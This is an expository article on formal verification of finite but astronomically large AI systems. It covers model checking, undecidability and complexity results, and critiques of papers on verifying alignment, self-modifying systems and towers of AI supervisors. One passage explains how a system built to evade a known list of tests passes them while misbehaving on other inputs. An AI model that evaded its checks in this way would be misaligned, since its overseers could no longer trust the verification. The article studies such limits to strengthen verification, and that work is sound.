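# Formal verification of finite but astronomically large AI systems

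## What it means to prove something about a finite system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a chip, a program or a trained neural network, has a stated property. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them, including those nobody thought of. Engineers have relied on such proofs for decades for circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Some researchers would like the same kind of guarantee for capable AI systems, because much of the worry about them concerns situations that no tester foresaw.

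An AI system on real hardware has finite memory, so it can be in only finitely many configurations. A computer that checked all of them could settle any precisely stated property, but there are too many for any computer to check. People disagree about whether proofs can still give guarantees about such systems, partly because they often have different questions in mind.

### A lift controller

Merz's *An introduction to model checking* works through a lift controller small enough for a computer to check completely. A *state* of the lift is a record of everything that can change: the floor where the cabin is, whether it is moving and in which direction, and which floors have a pending request. The *state space* is the set of all possible states, and a system with k bits of memory has at most 2^k of them. A *transition system* consists of a state space, the states in which the system may start,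 and a rule for which states can follow which. A state may have several successors, since a passenger on the third floor may or may not press the button.

The *specification* is the property one wants to prove, written in a formal language. Merz requires that the cabin never leave the range of existing floors and never pass a floor with a pending request. Both are *safety properties*, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. If a system violates a safety property, some finite run leads from a starting state to the bad event. "Every request is eventually served" is a *liveness property*, which only an infinite run can violate. Merz also checks this property, which takes about eight times as long with six floors.

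To check a safety property by brute force, a program keeps a list of states to examine, beginning with the starting states. It takes a state from the list, tests whether it is bad, and adds every successor it has not seen before. It stops at the first bad state or when the list runs out, and with finitely many states the list must run out. This is the simplest form of *model checking*, which uses an algorithm to check whether a transition system satisfies a specification. Merz ran it with the tool SPIN, which visited 6,151 states for a building with four floors, 35,721 for five and 194,556 for six, the last in just under ten seconds. Each added floor multiplied the count by between five and six. If that ratio held, a building with twenty floors would have more than 10^15 states.

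Another way to prove the same thing is to find an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and excludes the bad states. "The cabin is at an existing floor" is not inductive, because a cabin at the top floor and still moving up satisfies it, and the next step breaks it. A correct lift never reaches that state, but the condition does not exclude it. The fix is to add that a cabin moving up always has a pending request above it, and a cabin moving down always has one below it. Merz's controller starts the cabin only towards a request and stops it when it arrives at one, so every step preserves the stronger condition. This proof takes a few lines and would be no longer for six hundred floors.

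A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Brute-force search is both. Merz describes two common shortcuts, the first of which gives up soundness and the second completeness. To save memory, a tool may store a short code for each state instead of the full state. If two states share a code, the tool treats the second as already visited and does not search onward from it. It can therefore miss a violation, so finding none no longer proves the property. Alternatively, the tool may check a simplified model that allows everything the real system does and some things it does not. If the simplified model is safe, so is the system, but a violation in the model may be one that the real system cannot produce, in which case the tool cannot reach a verdict.

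### How fast the states multiply

State counts typically grow as the lift's does. In *Model Checking*, their lecture on receiving the Turing Award for inventing the method, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) explain that n processes with m states each can have m^n states together, and that an n-bit counter has 2^n. Researchers call this the state explosion problem. A 266-bit counter, a little over 33 bytes, has about 10^80 states, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that checked a billion billion states a second would need more than 10^54 years to check them all.

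Language models are far beyond that. They read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification* (2025). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, which is small by current standards, there are 50,000^4,096, or about 10^19,247, different full-length inputs. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives about 10^9,632 combinations of a full context and a next token for GPT-3, whose window was half as long, compared with roughly 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text.

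Most of those inputs are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts by assuming that only a small number b of tokens can sensibly follow any given text, which reduces the count to about 50,000 × b^4,095. If b is 10, that is still about 10^4,100. A safety proof probably can't be limited to meaningful contexts, because an attacker can type gibberish.

Zekri and colleagues enumerated every state of a small language model. They trained a GPT-like network with a context window of three digits on a string of forty binary digits. They then ran it on all fourteen possible strings of one to three digits and recorded the full transition table.

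A proof can cover a system with too many states to visit one by one, as the invariant for the lift suggests. Clarke and colleagues put the limit of plain enumeration at around a million states, but they also report that symbolic methods, which handle a huge set of states as one compact object, have checked many systems with astronomically large state spaces. A count of 10^19,247 states is therefore not by itself evidence that a property of a language model has no feasible proof. Feasibility depends on whether the states have enough regularity for a short argument to cover them all.

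### Sampling, tools and memory

A language model usually draws its next token at random, but it still has finitely many states. Zekri and colleagues treat each possible text that fits in the context window as a state. Each possible next token leads from the current text to a new one, with the probability the model assigns to that token. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out whenever a new one is added. The result is a *Markov chain*, a transition system with probabilities on its steps.

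But the randomness affects which specifications make sense. The last stage of such a model gives every token a probability above zero, and Zekri and colleagues show that the chain can therefore get from any full-length text to any other. This means that "the model never writes this sentence", taken literally, is false for a freely sampled model, however well trained. A specification worth proving has to bound the sentence's probability, apply to a model that always picks the most likely token, or include a filter that blocks the sentence.

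Tools and external memory can expand what a language model can compute. Schuurmans notes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that a deterministic model with a bounded window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of states. He then connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to an external memory through a loop that fetches a prompt from memory, passes it to the model, scans the output for instructions of the form "set this variable to that value", carries them out and fetches the next prompt. With a suitable set of prompts, and no change to the model's weights, the combination simulated a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited storage, and a universal one can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows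 universality without the external memory, relying on the model's ordinary token-by-token generation.

Universality in this sense requires unlimited storage, which no real machine has. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10^12 bits, so attaching one multiplies the number of states by up to 2 to the power of 8 × 10^12, but the total is still finite. In practice, verification must now cover the model, the loop, the contents of the memory and whatever the tools can alter as one system. A verifier can assume that the parts nobody can describe exactly, such as the web, may return anything. That assumption is safe, but it can make a true property impossible to prove if the property holds only because the web behaves better than the worst case.

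### Three questions

The lift also serves to separate three questions that are easy to run together.

1. The *single-system question*: does this one finite system, say the lift with six floors, have the property?
2. The *size-bounded question*: do all systems of a given kind have it, up to a stated size N? Here, all lifts with at most N floors.
3. The *all-sizes question*: do all finite systems of the kind have it, with no bound on size?

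Given enough time, enumeration settles the single-system question, and also the size-bounded question, since there are only finitely many systems to check. For the all-sizes question, a search through buildings with one floor, two floors, three floors and so on will eventually find a violation of the property if one exists, but will never end if none does. No algorithm can answer the all-sizes question for every kind of system and every property. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, makes this precise for logical sentences about finite structures.

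Some families of systems can still be proved correct at every size. The lift's invariant does not involve the number of floors, so it proves the lift correct for any number of them. Clarke and colleagues note that for many designs built from identical parts, checking one fixed size is enough to establish correctness at every size.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the theory of verification, contains a ten-line program that takes an even number above two, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. The program never crashes on 32-bit integers. The essay leaves open whether it ever crashes on 64-bit integers, even though there are only finitely many of them. For integers of any size, proving that it never crashes would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since the eighteenth century.

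Much of the dispute about verifying AI arises because people are asking different questions from this list. Critics who cite undecidability are asking the all-sizes question, or asking about a single verifier that must handle every possible program. Defenders who reply that computers are finite are asking the single-system question, so they and the critics can both be right. Verifying a deployed model with fixed weights is a single-system question. A guarantee for any network of up to a trillion parameters that a given training method might produce is size-bounded, and a theorem about an architecture at every width addresses an all-sizes question. Pointing out that computers are finite also doesn't address how much computation a proof would require, which is most of the problem for a model with 10^19,247 inputs.

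### First-order logic and finite structures

Stating the size-bounded and all-sizes questions exactly requires some definitions from logic. A *signature* is a list of symbols for relations, functions and constants. For transition systems it might contain Start(x), Step(x, y) and Bad(x). A *finite structure* gives these symbols a meaning. For a transition system, it consists of a finite set of elements, which are the states, and specifies which are start states, which are bad and which pairs form a step. *First-order logic* builds sentences from the symbols using "and", "or", "not" and "if", plus the phrases "for every element" and "there is an element". Its sentences can quantify over elements but not over sets of elements. A computer can check whether a sentence about every pair of elements is true in a structure with n elements by trying all n² pairs.

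One structure is easy to handle in this way, but handling all structures up to size N is much harder, because a single two-place relation such as Step can hold in 2^(n²) different ways on n elements. For n = 17, that is already about 10^87 ways.

First-order logic cannot express "some run leads from a start state to a bad state", because a run may have any length. But it can express the conditions that make P an inductive invariant: every start state satisfies P; if x satisfies P and Step(x, y) holds, then y satisfies P; and no bad state satisfies P. Each condition involves at most one step, which is why so much verification consists of searching for a suitable P. One way to find candidates is Craig interpolation, which takes a proof that A implies B and extracts an intermediate formula containing only symbols that A and B share.

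### Undecidable, and decidable but too costly

A family of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every question in the family correctly. The standard example is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. The proof that no algorithm can do this for all programs originates in Alan Turing's work of 1936. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. *Rice's theorem* extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. For instance, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary program whether its output is always the square of its input.

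Both theorems concern programs with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with k bits and no outside input must either halt or return to an earlier state within 2^k steps, and once it repeats a state it loops forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such machines, but deciding it can take up to 2^k steps. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* illustrates how little this helps by giving every loop in a program a counter that stops it after 2^100 iterations. The program now provably terminates, but it behaves the same on any real computer and is exactly as hard to verify as before.

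Complexity theory classifies decidable families of questions by how the computing resources needed to answer them grow with n, the length of the written question. *P* contains the families that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Searching a transition system for a reachable bad state is in P if the question lists every state. The question usually gives a program instead, which is exponentially shorter than the list.

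*NP* contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this circuit ever output 1?" is in NP, and the certificate is an input that makes the circuit output 1. *coNP* contains the problems where every "no" answer has such a certificate, such as "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" Safety claims tend to have this form, since one counterexample refutes them but a true claim is not guaranteed to have a short proof.

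*PSPACE* allows a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Deciding whether a program with n true-or-false variables can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. Clarke and colleagues therefore call state explosion unavoidable in the worst case, assuming that P and PSPACE differ. *NEXP* is like NP, but its certificates can be exponentially long and are checked in exponential time. Deciding whether a first-order sentence fails in some structure with at most N elements, with N written in binary, is in NEXP because the failing structure can be exponentially large. *EXPSPACE* allows exponential memory.

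P, NP, PSPACE, NEXP and EXPSPACE each contain the one before, and coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than NEXP and that PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE, though nearly everyone in the field expects that it does. These classes sort infinite families of problems by the difficulty of their hardest members. A single trained network therefore belongs to no class, and it may be much easier to verify than the hardest network of its size.

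## Undecidability theorems, and whether finiteness escapes them

### The argument from Rice's theorem

Several authors have argued from undecidability theorems that nobody can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues state this argument clearly and propose a way round it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The argument and the proposal both appeared earlier in their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024).

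One proof that alignment is undecidable sets aside the difficulty of writing down what people want and assumes a *judge function*, a program that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A model counts as aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. Some programs meet this condition and others don't, and whether a program meets it depends only on what the program computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary program whether it is aligned.

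They also build a counterexample directly, using the trick that proves the halting problem undecidable. For any supposed verifier V, someone can write a model that runs V on the model's own code and then behaves in a way that makes V's verdict false.

Robots need a separate proof, because a robot keeps reacting to its surroundings and never finishes computing. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) give one in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. Suppose a robot that only idles obeys the traffic rules and some other robot breaks them. They construct a robot that idles while running a Turing machine in the background, a few instructions per cycle, and switches to the rule-breaker's program if the machine halts. This robot breaks the traffic rules if and only if the Turing machine halts, so a general method for checking whether robots obey the rules would solve the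 halting problem. The proof assumes the robots have universal processors or can send computations to an outside machine that has one. They also note that the question is decidable when finite automata describe both the robot's behaviour and the property.

These results all concern a verifier that must be right about every program, and they all need unlimited memory somewhere. Melo and colleagues answer the objection that real computers are finite by arguing that checking one takes a much larger computer, which would itself need a still larger one, and so on without end. This overstates the memory required. A checker can check a deterministic k-bit machine with no outside input by simulating it for 2^k steps. Counting the steps takes about k more bits, so roughly twice the memory is enough. The obstacle is time, since 2^100 steps is already about 10^30. The counterexample is also weaker for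 finite machines. It requires a model that runs V, which takes at least as much memory as V does, so the argument doesn't rule out a V that is right about every program too small to run it.

### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues conclude that alignment should come from how a system is built rather than from inspecting an arbitrary system afterwards. If developers have a finite set of models proved to be aligned and a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment, they can build infinitely many systems from them, all of which are aligned.

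This is true, but it assumes that suitable operations exist, as they do for halting. One layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, and so does any finite stack of layers, so the stack always halts. Connecting two aligned models, however, does not always produce an aligned model. Suppose the judge approves an output only when it differs from the input by at most 1. A model that adds 1 to its input is aligned, but two of them in a row add 2, so the judge rejects the result.

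They offer two methods for a model that always halts. If its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a computer can run the model on all 2^L of them and apply the judge to each output. They call this approach decidable but intractable. Alternatively, developers can use the judge as a filter, so that the system replaces any rejected output with one the judge is known to approve. The combined system is aligned by construction, and the proof is just as short for a model with a trillion parameters. But alignment then depends entirely on the judge, which must be a correct program that always terminates and is fast enough to run on every output. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

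Agents complicate this, because an agent runs a model in a loop and may never stop. A judge that rates single outputs also doesn't rate the combined effect of a long series of them. Melo and colleagues therefore require the whole system to reach a final state, for instance with a global step counter. They also suggest a utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), in which the cost C(t) of running for time t eventually exceeds any reward R(s). The counter guarantees halting, but the utility function does so only if the system really maximises U. They can't assume that it does, because they set out to answer whether a trained system pursues the goal it was given.

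A program can halt on every input and still have undecidable properties if there are infinitely many inputs, so their claim that other properties become decidable once halting is decidable isn't quite right. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that, on input n, simulates the machine for n steps and outputs "bad" if it has halted by then, and "good" otherwise. This program always stops, but it outputs "bad" for some n if and only if the Turing machine halts, which is undecidable. A fixed limit on the total number of steps helps, because a system that stops within T steps can read at most T symbols, which leaves finitely many cases. A system also doesn't have to halt to be verifiable. Merz's lift controller runs forever, and SPIN checked it completely because its memory was finite.

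Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not produce it, and that their paper rephrases established theorems. They also want the bound to be tractable, around 2^80 cases rather than 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 cases would take two weeks at a billion billion checks a second, but for a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, that would cover only inputs of about five tokens.

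### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is a more direct obstacle than Rice's theorem to the hope that finiteness will help, because it concerns only finite structures. It states that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is true in some finite structure. This holds even when the signature contains only a single two-place relation symbol.

The proof translates each Turing machine M into a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts on a blank tape. Such a structure is a complete record of M's run. Its elements serve both as moments in time and as cells of the tape. The signature has an order relation, a relation One(p, t) meaning that cell p holds a 1 at time t, and for every state q of the machine a relation Head_q(p, t), meaning that at time t the machine is in state q with its head on cell p. The sentence combines four requirements:

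1. The order relation arranges the elements in a line with a first element.
2. At the first time, every cell is blank and M is in its starting state, with its head on the first cell.
3. From each time to the next, the state, the head position and the cell under the head change as M's rules dictate, and all other cells stay the same.
4. At some time, M is in a halting state.

First-order logic can express "the next time", because y comes next after x if x is before y and no element lies between them. Now take a machine with two rules. In state a it writes a 1, moves right and goes to state b. In state b it writes a 1, moves right and halts. Three elements are enough to record its run:

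| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | blank, head in state a | blank | blank |
| Time 1 | 1 | blank, head in state b | blank |
| Time 2 | 1 | 1 | blank, head halted |

In general, a machine that halts after s steps has a record with s + 1 elements, because its head cannot travel further than s cells. If the machine never halts, no finite structure satisfies all four requirements. Every time in a finite line is a finite number of steps from the first, so the record must match the real run at every time, and the real run never reaches a halting state. The proof uses finiteness here because an infinite structure could contain times that cannot be reached from the start in a finite number of steps, and the halting state could appear at one of those.

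An algorithm that decided whether such sentences are true in some finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem. Searching size by size will find a finite model whenever one exists, but no program can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. A program can list the sentences that are true in all structures, finite and infinite, because by Gödel's completeness theorem each one has a proof. Restricting the structures to finite ones therefore makes listing the true sentences harder.

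It also follows that no computable function gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest finite model for every sentence that has one. With such a function, an algorithm could decide whether a sentence has a finite model by searching up to the bound. A family of systems with a short description may therefore first violate a safety claim at a size that no general method can predict.

### The argument against the finite escape

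Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem (his Theorem 4) to argue against Melo and colleagues. By AGI he means a system that can compute anything a Turing machine can and can rewrite itself without limit. He grants that exhaustive search settles any question about one fixed finite structure, but he thinks a useful guarantee must hold across all finite hardware configurations, because nobody knows which one a self-modifying system will end up in.

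Theorem 5 divides every verification strategy into two cases. If the domain is infinite, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no fixed consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove every true statement. If the domain is finite, either the certificate covers a single structure and doesn't generalise, or it is meant to cover all finite structures and Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies.

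This division leaves out the case where size is bounded. Gumbau Mezquita discusses verifying "all configurations up to size n, for all n", which is the same as verifying all finite configurations. But if N is fixed at a single value, such as the total memory of a data centre, Trakhtenbrot's proof no longer works, because it needs larger and larger structures to record longer and longer runs. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Gumbau Mezquita treats separately in a claimed trilemma between soundness, completeness and tractability.

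Even for the all-sizes question, Theorem 5 does not rule out partial verification. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that certifies every true claim of this kind, but it allows a sound verifier that certifies some of them and returns no verdict on the rest. The lift's invariant, for example, is a proof for every number of floors, and no undecidability theorem invalidates it.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

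Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 7 concerns whether safety survives self-modification, which he represents as a computable function Φ that takes a program and returns its next version. He assumes that Φ treats two programs alike if they compute the same thing, and that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program which never outputs anything counts as unsafe and that its next version is unsafe too. Whether a program's status, safe or unsafe, stays the same under Φ depends only on what the program computes, and it stays the same for some programs but not others. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide which programs keep their status.

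The proof works, but it does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's corollary that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe even when the current version is known to be safe. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an output on every input, and the next version behaves like the current one on input 0 but gives no output on anything else. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct. The undecidable question in the example is whether the current program is safe.

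The corollary does hold for other choices of Φ. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs something but never outputs "attack", and Φ replaces every output "wait" with "attack". A safe program then stays safe only if it never outputs "wait", and no algorithm can decide that for every program already known to be safe. So some forms of self-modification have effects that nobody can predict in general, though the theorem doesn't show that all forms do.

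With fixed memory, verifying a self-modifying system is still a finite-state problem. The program occupies some of the machine's k bits, so each state includes the current program, and rewriting that program is just another step. Every version the system will ever go through therefore appears in the runs of one transition system with at most 2^k states. "No version ever does anything bad" is a safety property of that system, and exhaustive search can decide it in principle. Finding a short proof is harder than for a fixed program, because an inductive invariant must also limit which programs can ever be in memory.

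Some proofs about self-modifying systems are easy. If all outputs pass through a judge filter stored in memory that the model cannot write to, the model can rewrite itself forever without any unapproved output getting out. This seems to contradict Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe. In a discussion of such shields, he answers that restricting Φ takes the system outside Theorem 7 but removes some of its capacity for self-improvement. That loss is a reasonable point, but his answer also means that certification doesn't require the system to stop changing.

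### Supervisors and tests

Theorem 8 concerns whether AI systems can supervise one another in a tower where each system checks the one below it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor too weak to represent everything the lower system can do will miss some violations, while one that can represent all of it is itself an AGI that rewrites itself, so Theorem 7 applies to it. Adding another supervisor repeats the difficulty, so a tower of any height has a top level that nobody has certified.

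The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a supervisor doesn't have to. If the system being checked has to supply a proof, the supervisor doesn't need to match it either. Checking that a condition is an inductive invariant means checking three statements about single steps, however hard the invariant was to find. The tower of supervisors can then end in a small, fixed proof checker that people examine once. Gumbau Mezquita himself describes this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, and notes that it would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. People would still have to trust the specification and the hardware, and a short enough proof would have to exist.

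Theorem 9 applies to verifiers that examine only a finite set of inputs at each stage and never reject a system that behaves correctly on those inputs. Since a computable function fixes the list of inputs in advance, someone can build a sequence of systems that behave correctly on every listed input and misbehave on all the others. The verifier approves every system in the sequence, even though all of them are unsafe.

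This theorem is about testing, where the verifier's verdict may depend only on how the system responds to the inputs on the list. It doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program. For example, anyone can prove, without running it, that a program whose only instruction is to output 0 does so on infinitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks verifiers that reason from code in saying that any verifier that finishes must look at a bounded fragment of behaviour.

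The proof also needs infinitely many inputs, so that some input always lies outside the list of tests. If inputs have a fixed length, a tester could in principle try them all. In practice no tester can do this for a language model, and a system built to evade a known list of tests will evade it just as well when the number of possible inputs is finite. Choosing the tests secretly and at random helps somewhat. A model that misbehaves on 1% of inputs has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of passing a thousand such tests. A model that misbehaves on only one input will pass nearly every time, and an attacker may find that input.

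### When a guarantee has to cover every size

Gumbau Mezquita is right that the all-sizes question sometimes matters. Software companies often don't know how much memory their customers' machines have, so they would like to know that a program is safe on all of them. No algorithm can decide this for every program. For example, a program might simulate a Turing machine, stop harmlessly if it runs out of memory, and delete the customer's files if the simulated machine halts. This program is safe at every memory size exactly if the simulated machine never halts. The question is decidable for each particular computer, but a program that is safe on a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory may be unsafe on one with sixteen.

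An AI system that can rent more computers raises the same difficulty. Its developers could choose an N larger than all the memory on Earth and call the question size-bounded, but this would not help, because exhaustive checking becomes infeasible at far smaller sizes. The only proof short enough to find might be one that works for every size. The developers would need a proof only for their own design, and they can look for one without an algorithm that works for all designs.

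A model with fixed weights on known hardware doesn't require such a guarantee. Developers can also certify each upgrade separately. Gumbau Mezquita objects that certification takes time, so a system that keeps running during an upgrade will act for a while without a certificate. Developers can avoid this by keeping the new version switched off until they have certified it, if they can tolerate the delay.

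### Parameterised verification and cutoffs

*Parameterised verification* is the problem of deciding whether a system made of n copies of a component is correct for every n. Engineers who design communication protocols have dealt with it for decades. Clarke, Talupur and Veith (2006) mention two standard examples: protocols that keep several processors' copies of the same data consistent, and protocols that stop two processes from using a resource at once. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, showed that the problem is undecidable in general, even though the system is finite for each n.

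*Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues) describes the usual way to prove results of this kind, which resembles the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The proof simulates a *two-counter machine*, a program with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. One component follows the program, and n others jointly store the counters. They can store values up to n, and no counter can exceed n in n steps, so n + 1 components can simulate n steps. If the two-counter machine halts, some large enough system in the family will simulate it until it does.

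Many restricted families, however, have a *cutoff*, a number c such that checking systems with up to c components settles the answer for all sizes. A cutoff theorem thus gives a restricted family the kind of bound that Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out in general.

Bloem and colleagues use a scheduler devised by Robin Milner as an example. Identical components form a ring and pass around a token that carries no information. A component that has the token activates its task, passes the token on, and activates the task again only when the token has come back and the task has finished. The property that no component ever restarts its task too early concerns one component at a time. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) restates Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem that the cutoff for such properties is 2.

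The reason is that, in a ring of a hundred components, the other 99 affect any one component, A, only by taking the token and later giving it back. A cannot detect how many components handled the token in between, and the specification language cannot express the number of steps. If a single component, B, replaces the 99, it can take the token whenever A sends it and return it whenever A got it back in the large ring, because the theorem assumes that every component keeps receiving the token and passing it on. A can therefore do anything in the ring of two that it can do in the ring of a hundred. The converse also holds, because the 99 can pass the token along while B would have been holding it. So if A can restart its task too early in one ring, it can do so in the other.

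This greatly reduces the work. If a component has six states, a ring of two has at most 36 combined states, while a ring of a hundred can have up to 6^100, or about 10^78. Checking the property for the ring of two settles it for every other size.

Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, extend the method to properties that mention k components at once. In a ring the cutoff is then 2k. One can think of this as the k components themselves plus, in each gap between neighbours, one stand-in for all the components there. The size of a cutoff, and whether there is one at all, depends heavily on how the components communicate:

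| How the components communicate | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Ring, with a token that carries no information | 2k, for properties of k components |
| Every component linked to every other, or all linked to one hub, with the same kind of token | k + 1, for properties of k components |
| Each component can test whether some other component is in a given state | Number of states of one component, plus 2 |
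| Each component can test whether all the others are in given states, with some restrictions | Twice the number of states of one component, plus 1 |
| Ring, with a token that carries one bit | None, and the problem is undecidable |

A single bit on the token is enough to make the problem undecidable. Aminof and colleagues also show that, for some families of networks, a cutoff exists for every k but no algorithm can compute it.

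These theorems apply to systems made of copies of one component, so they don't fit neural networks of different widths, since training gives each network its own weights. They are a somewhat better fit for groups of identical AI agents that take turns using a shared resource. The ring cutoffs don't depend on how many states each agent has, so verifying a ring of two agents could be enough to prove a property of a ring of a thousand. But somebody would still have to verify the two-agent ring, and each agent in it could be a language model.

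## Complexity theorems on the cost of an exact answer

Complexity theorems relate the computation needed to answer a question to the question's length, so they depend on how the question is written down. Results that seem to disagree often differ only in how they measure length.

### Graphs and programs

Brute-force search examines each step of a system at most once, so its running time is proportional to the length of the input when the input lists every state and step. When the input gives only the program, the running time is exponential in the input's length. For example, a program with 20 true-or-false variables may fit on one page, but a list of its states would have about a million entries.

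The version that gives only the program is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Plain search can need far more, because it stores every state it has visited. Walter Savitch found an algorithm that avoids this in 1970. To decide whether a system with n-bit states can get from state a to state b within 2^n steps, the algorithm tries every state m as a midpoint. It checks whether the system can get from a to m within 2^(n−1) steps, and from m to b within as many again. Each check works the same way, and after n halvings only single steps remain. The algorithm stores one midpoint for each of n levels, which for n = 20 is about 400 bits. But it may have to test around 2^420 single steps, whereas plain search visits about a million states. A problem can therefore be in PSPACE even if no one has a practical way to solve it.

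The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, because a short program can simulate any Turing machine that uses a limited number of tape cells. The program's variables record the tape, the head position and the machine's current state, as the relations do in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. One step of the machine changes only a few of these variables, so the update rules are short. If we call the accepting states bad, the program reaches a bad state exactly when the machine accepts. A fast method for checking all programs would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

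### A ReLU network that encodes a logic puzzle

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function such as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The standard verification problem is to decide whether any allowed input produces an output of interest, usually a bad one. One set of linear inequalities describes the allowed inputs, and another describes the outputs of interest.

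Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that this problem is NP-complete. Their hardness proof starts from 3SAT, a puzzle that was already known to be NP-complete. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

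1 − ReLU(1 − (x + y + (1 − z)))

If at least one of "x", "y" and "not z" is true, the inner sum is at least 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the expression equals 1. In the only other case, x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, so the sum is 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the expression equals 0. A network for a puzzle with 300 clauses needs 300 of these neurons and one output that adds up their results. The output can reach 300 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

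That last step assumes that the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. If every variable is 1/2, the inner sum of every clause is 3/2, so the network outputs 300 even when the puzzle has no solution. The construction therefore has to exclude fractions. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof, and their longer paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), explains that its method of excluding fractions did not exclude all of them. Fractions can instead be excluded with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), the distance between x and 1/2. For x between 0 and 1, this equals 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1, so the specification can require that value for every variable.

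Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. Their certificate records whether each ReLU is active (passing its input through) or inactive (returning 0). Once these choices are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a bad input consistent with them exists. It also follows that whenever there is a bad input, there is one of polynomial length. Before this was shown, the obvious certificate, a bad input that anyone can run the network on, might have been too long, because a certificate must have polynomial length.

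With k ReLUs there are at most 2^k such patterns, so the problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed k. But Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants can take only one negative value, zero and one positive value.

A "yes" answer to this problem means that the network is unsafe. Deciding whether the network is safe, meaning that no allowed input produces a bad output, is therefore coNP-complete.

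### Rounded numbers

Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits and round the results of arithmetic. Rounding can change whether a network has a property, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula, which can apply "and", "or" and "not" to individual bits of the outputs. They took this as evidence that rounding makes verification harder.

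Their proof encodes formulas such as "for every x there is a y that differs from x", which is true because y can be 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1. The encoding writes the two cases for x as the bits 01 and the matching choices for y as 10, and the specification checks that the two strings differ in every position. A formula with k "for every" variables has 2^k cases, so each number needs 2^k bits. The question stays short only because it gives the bit-width in binary, where 2^100 takes just 101 digits. No computer can store a number with 2^100 bits, so the theorem does not apply to an 8-bit chip.

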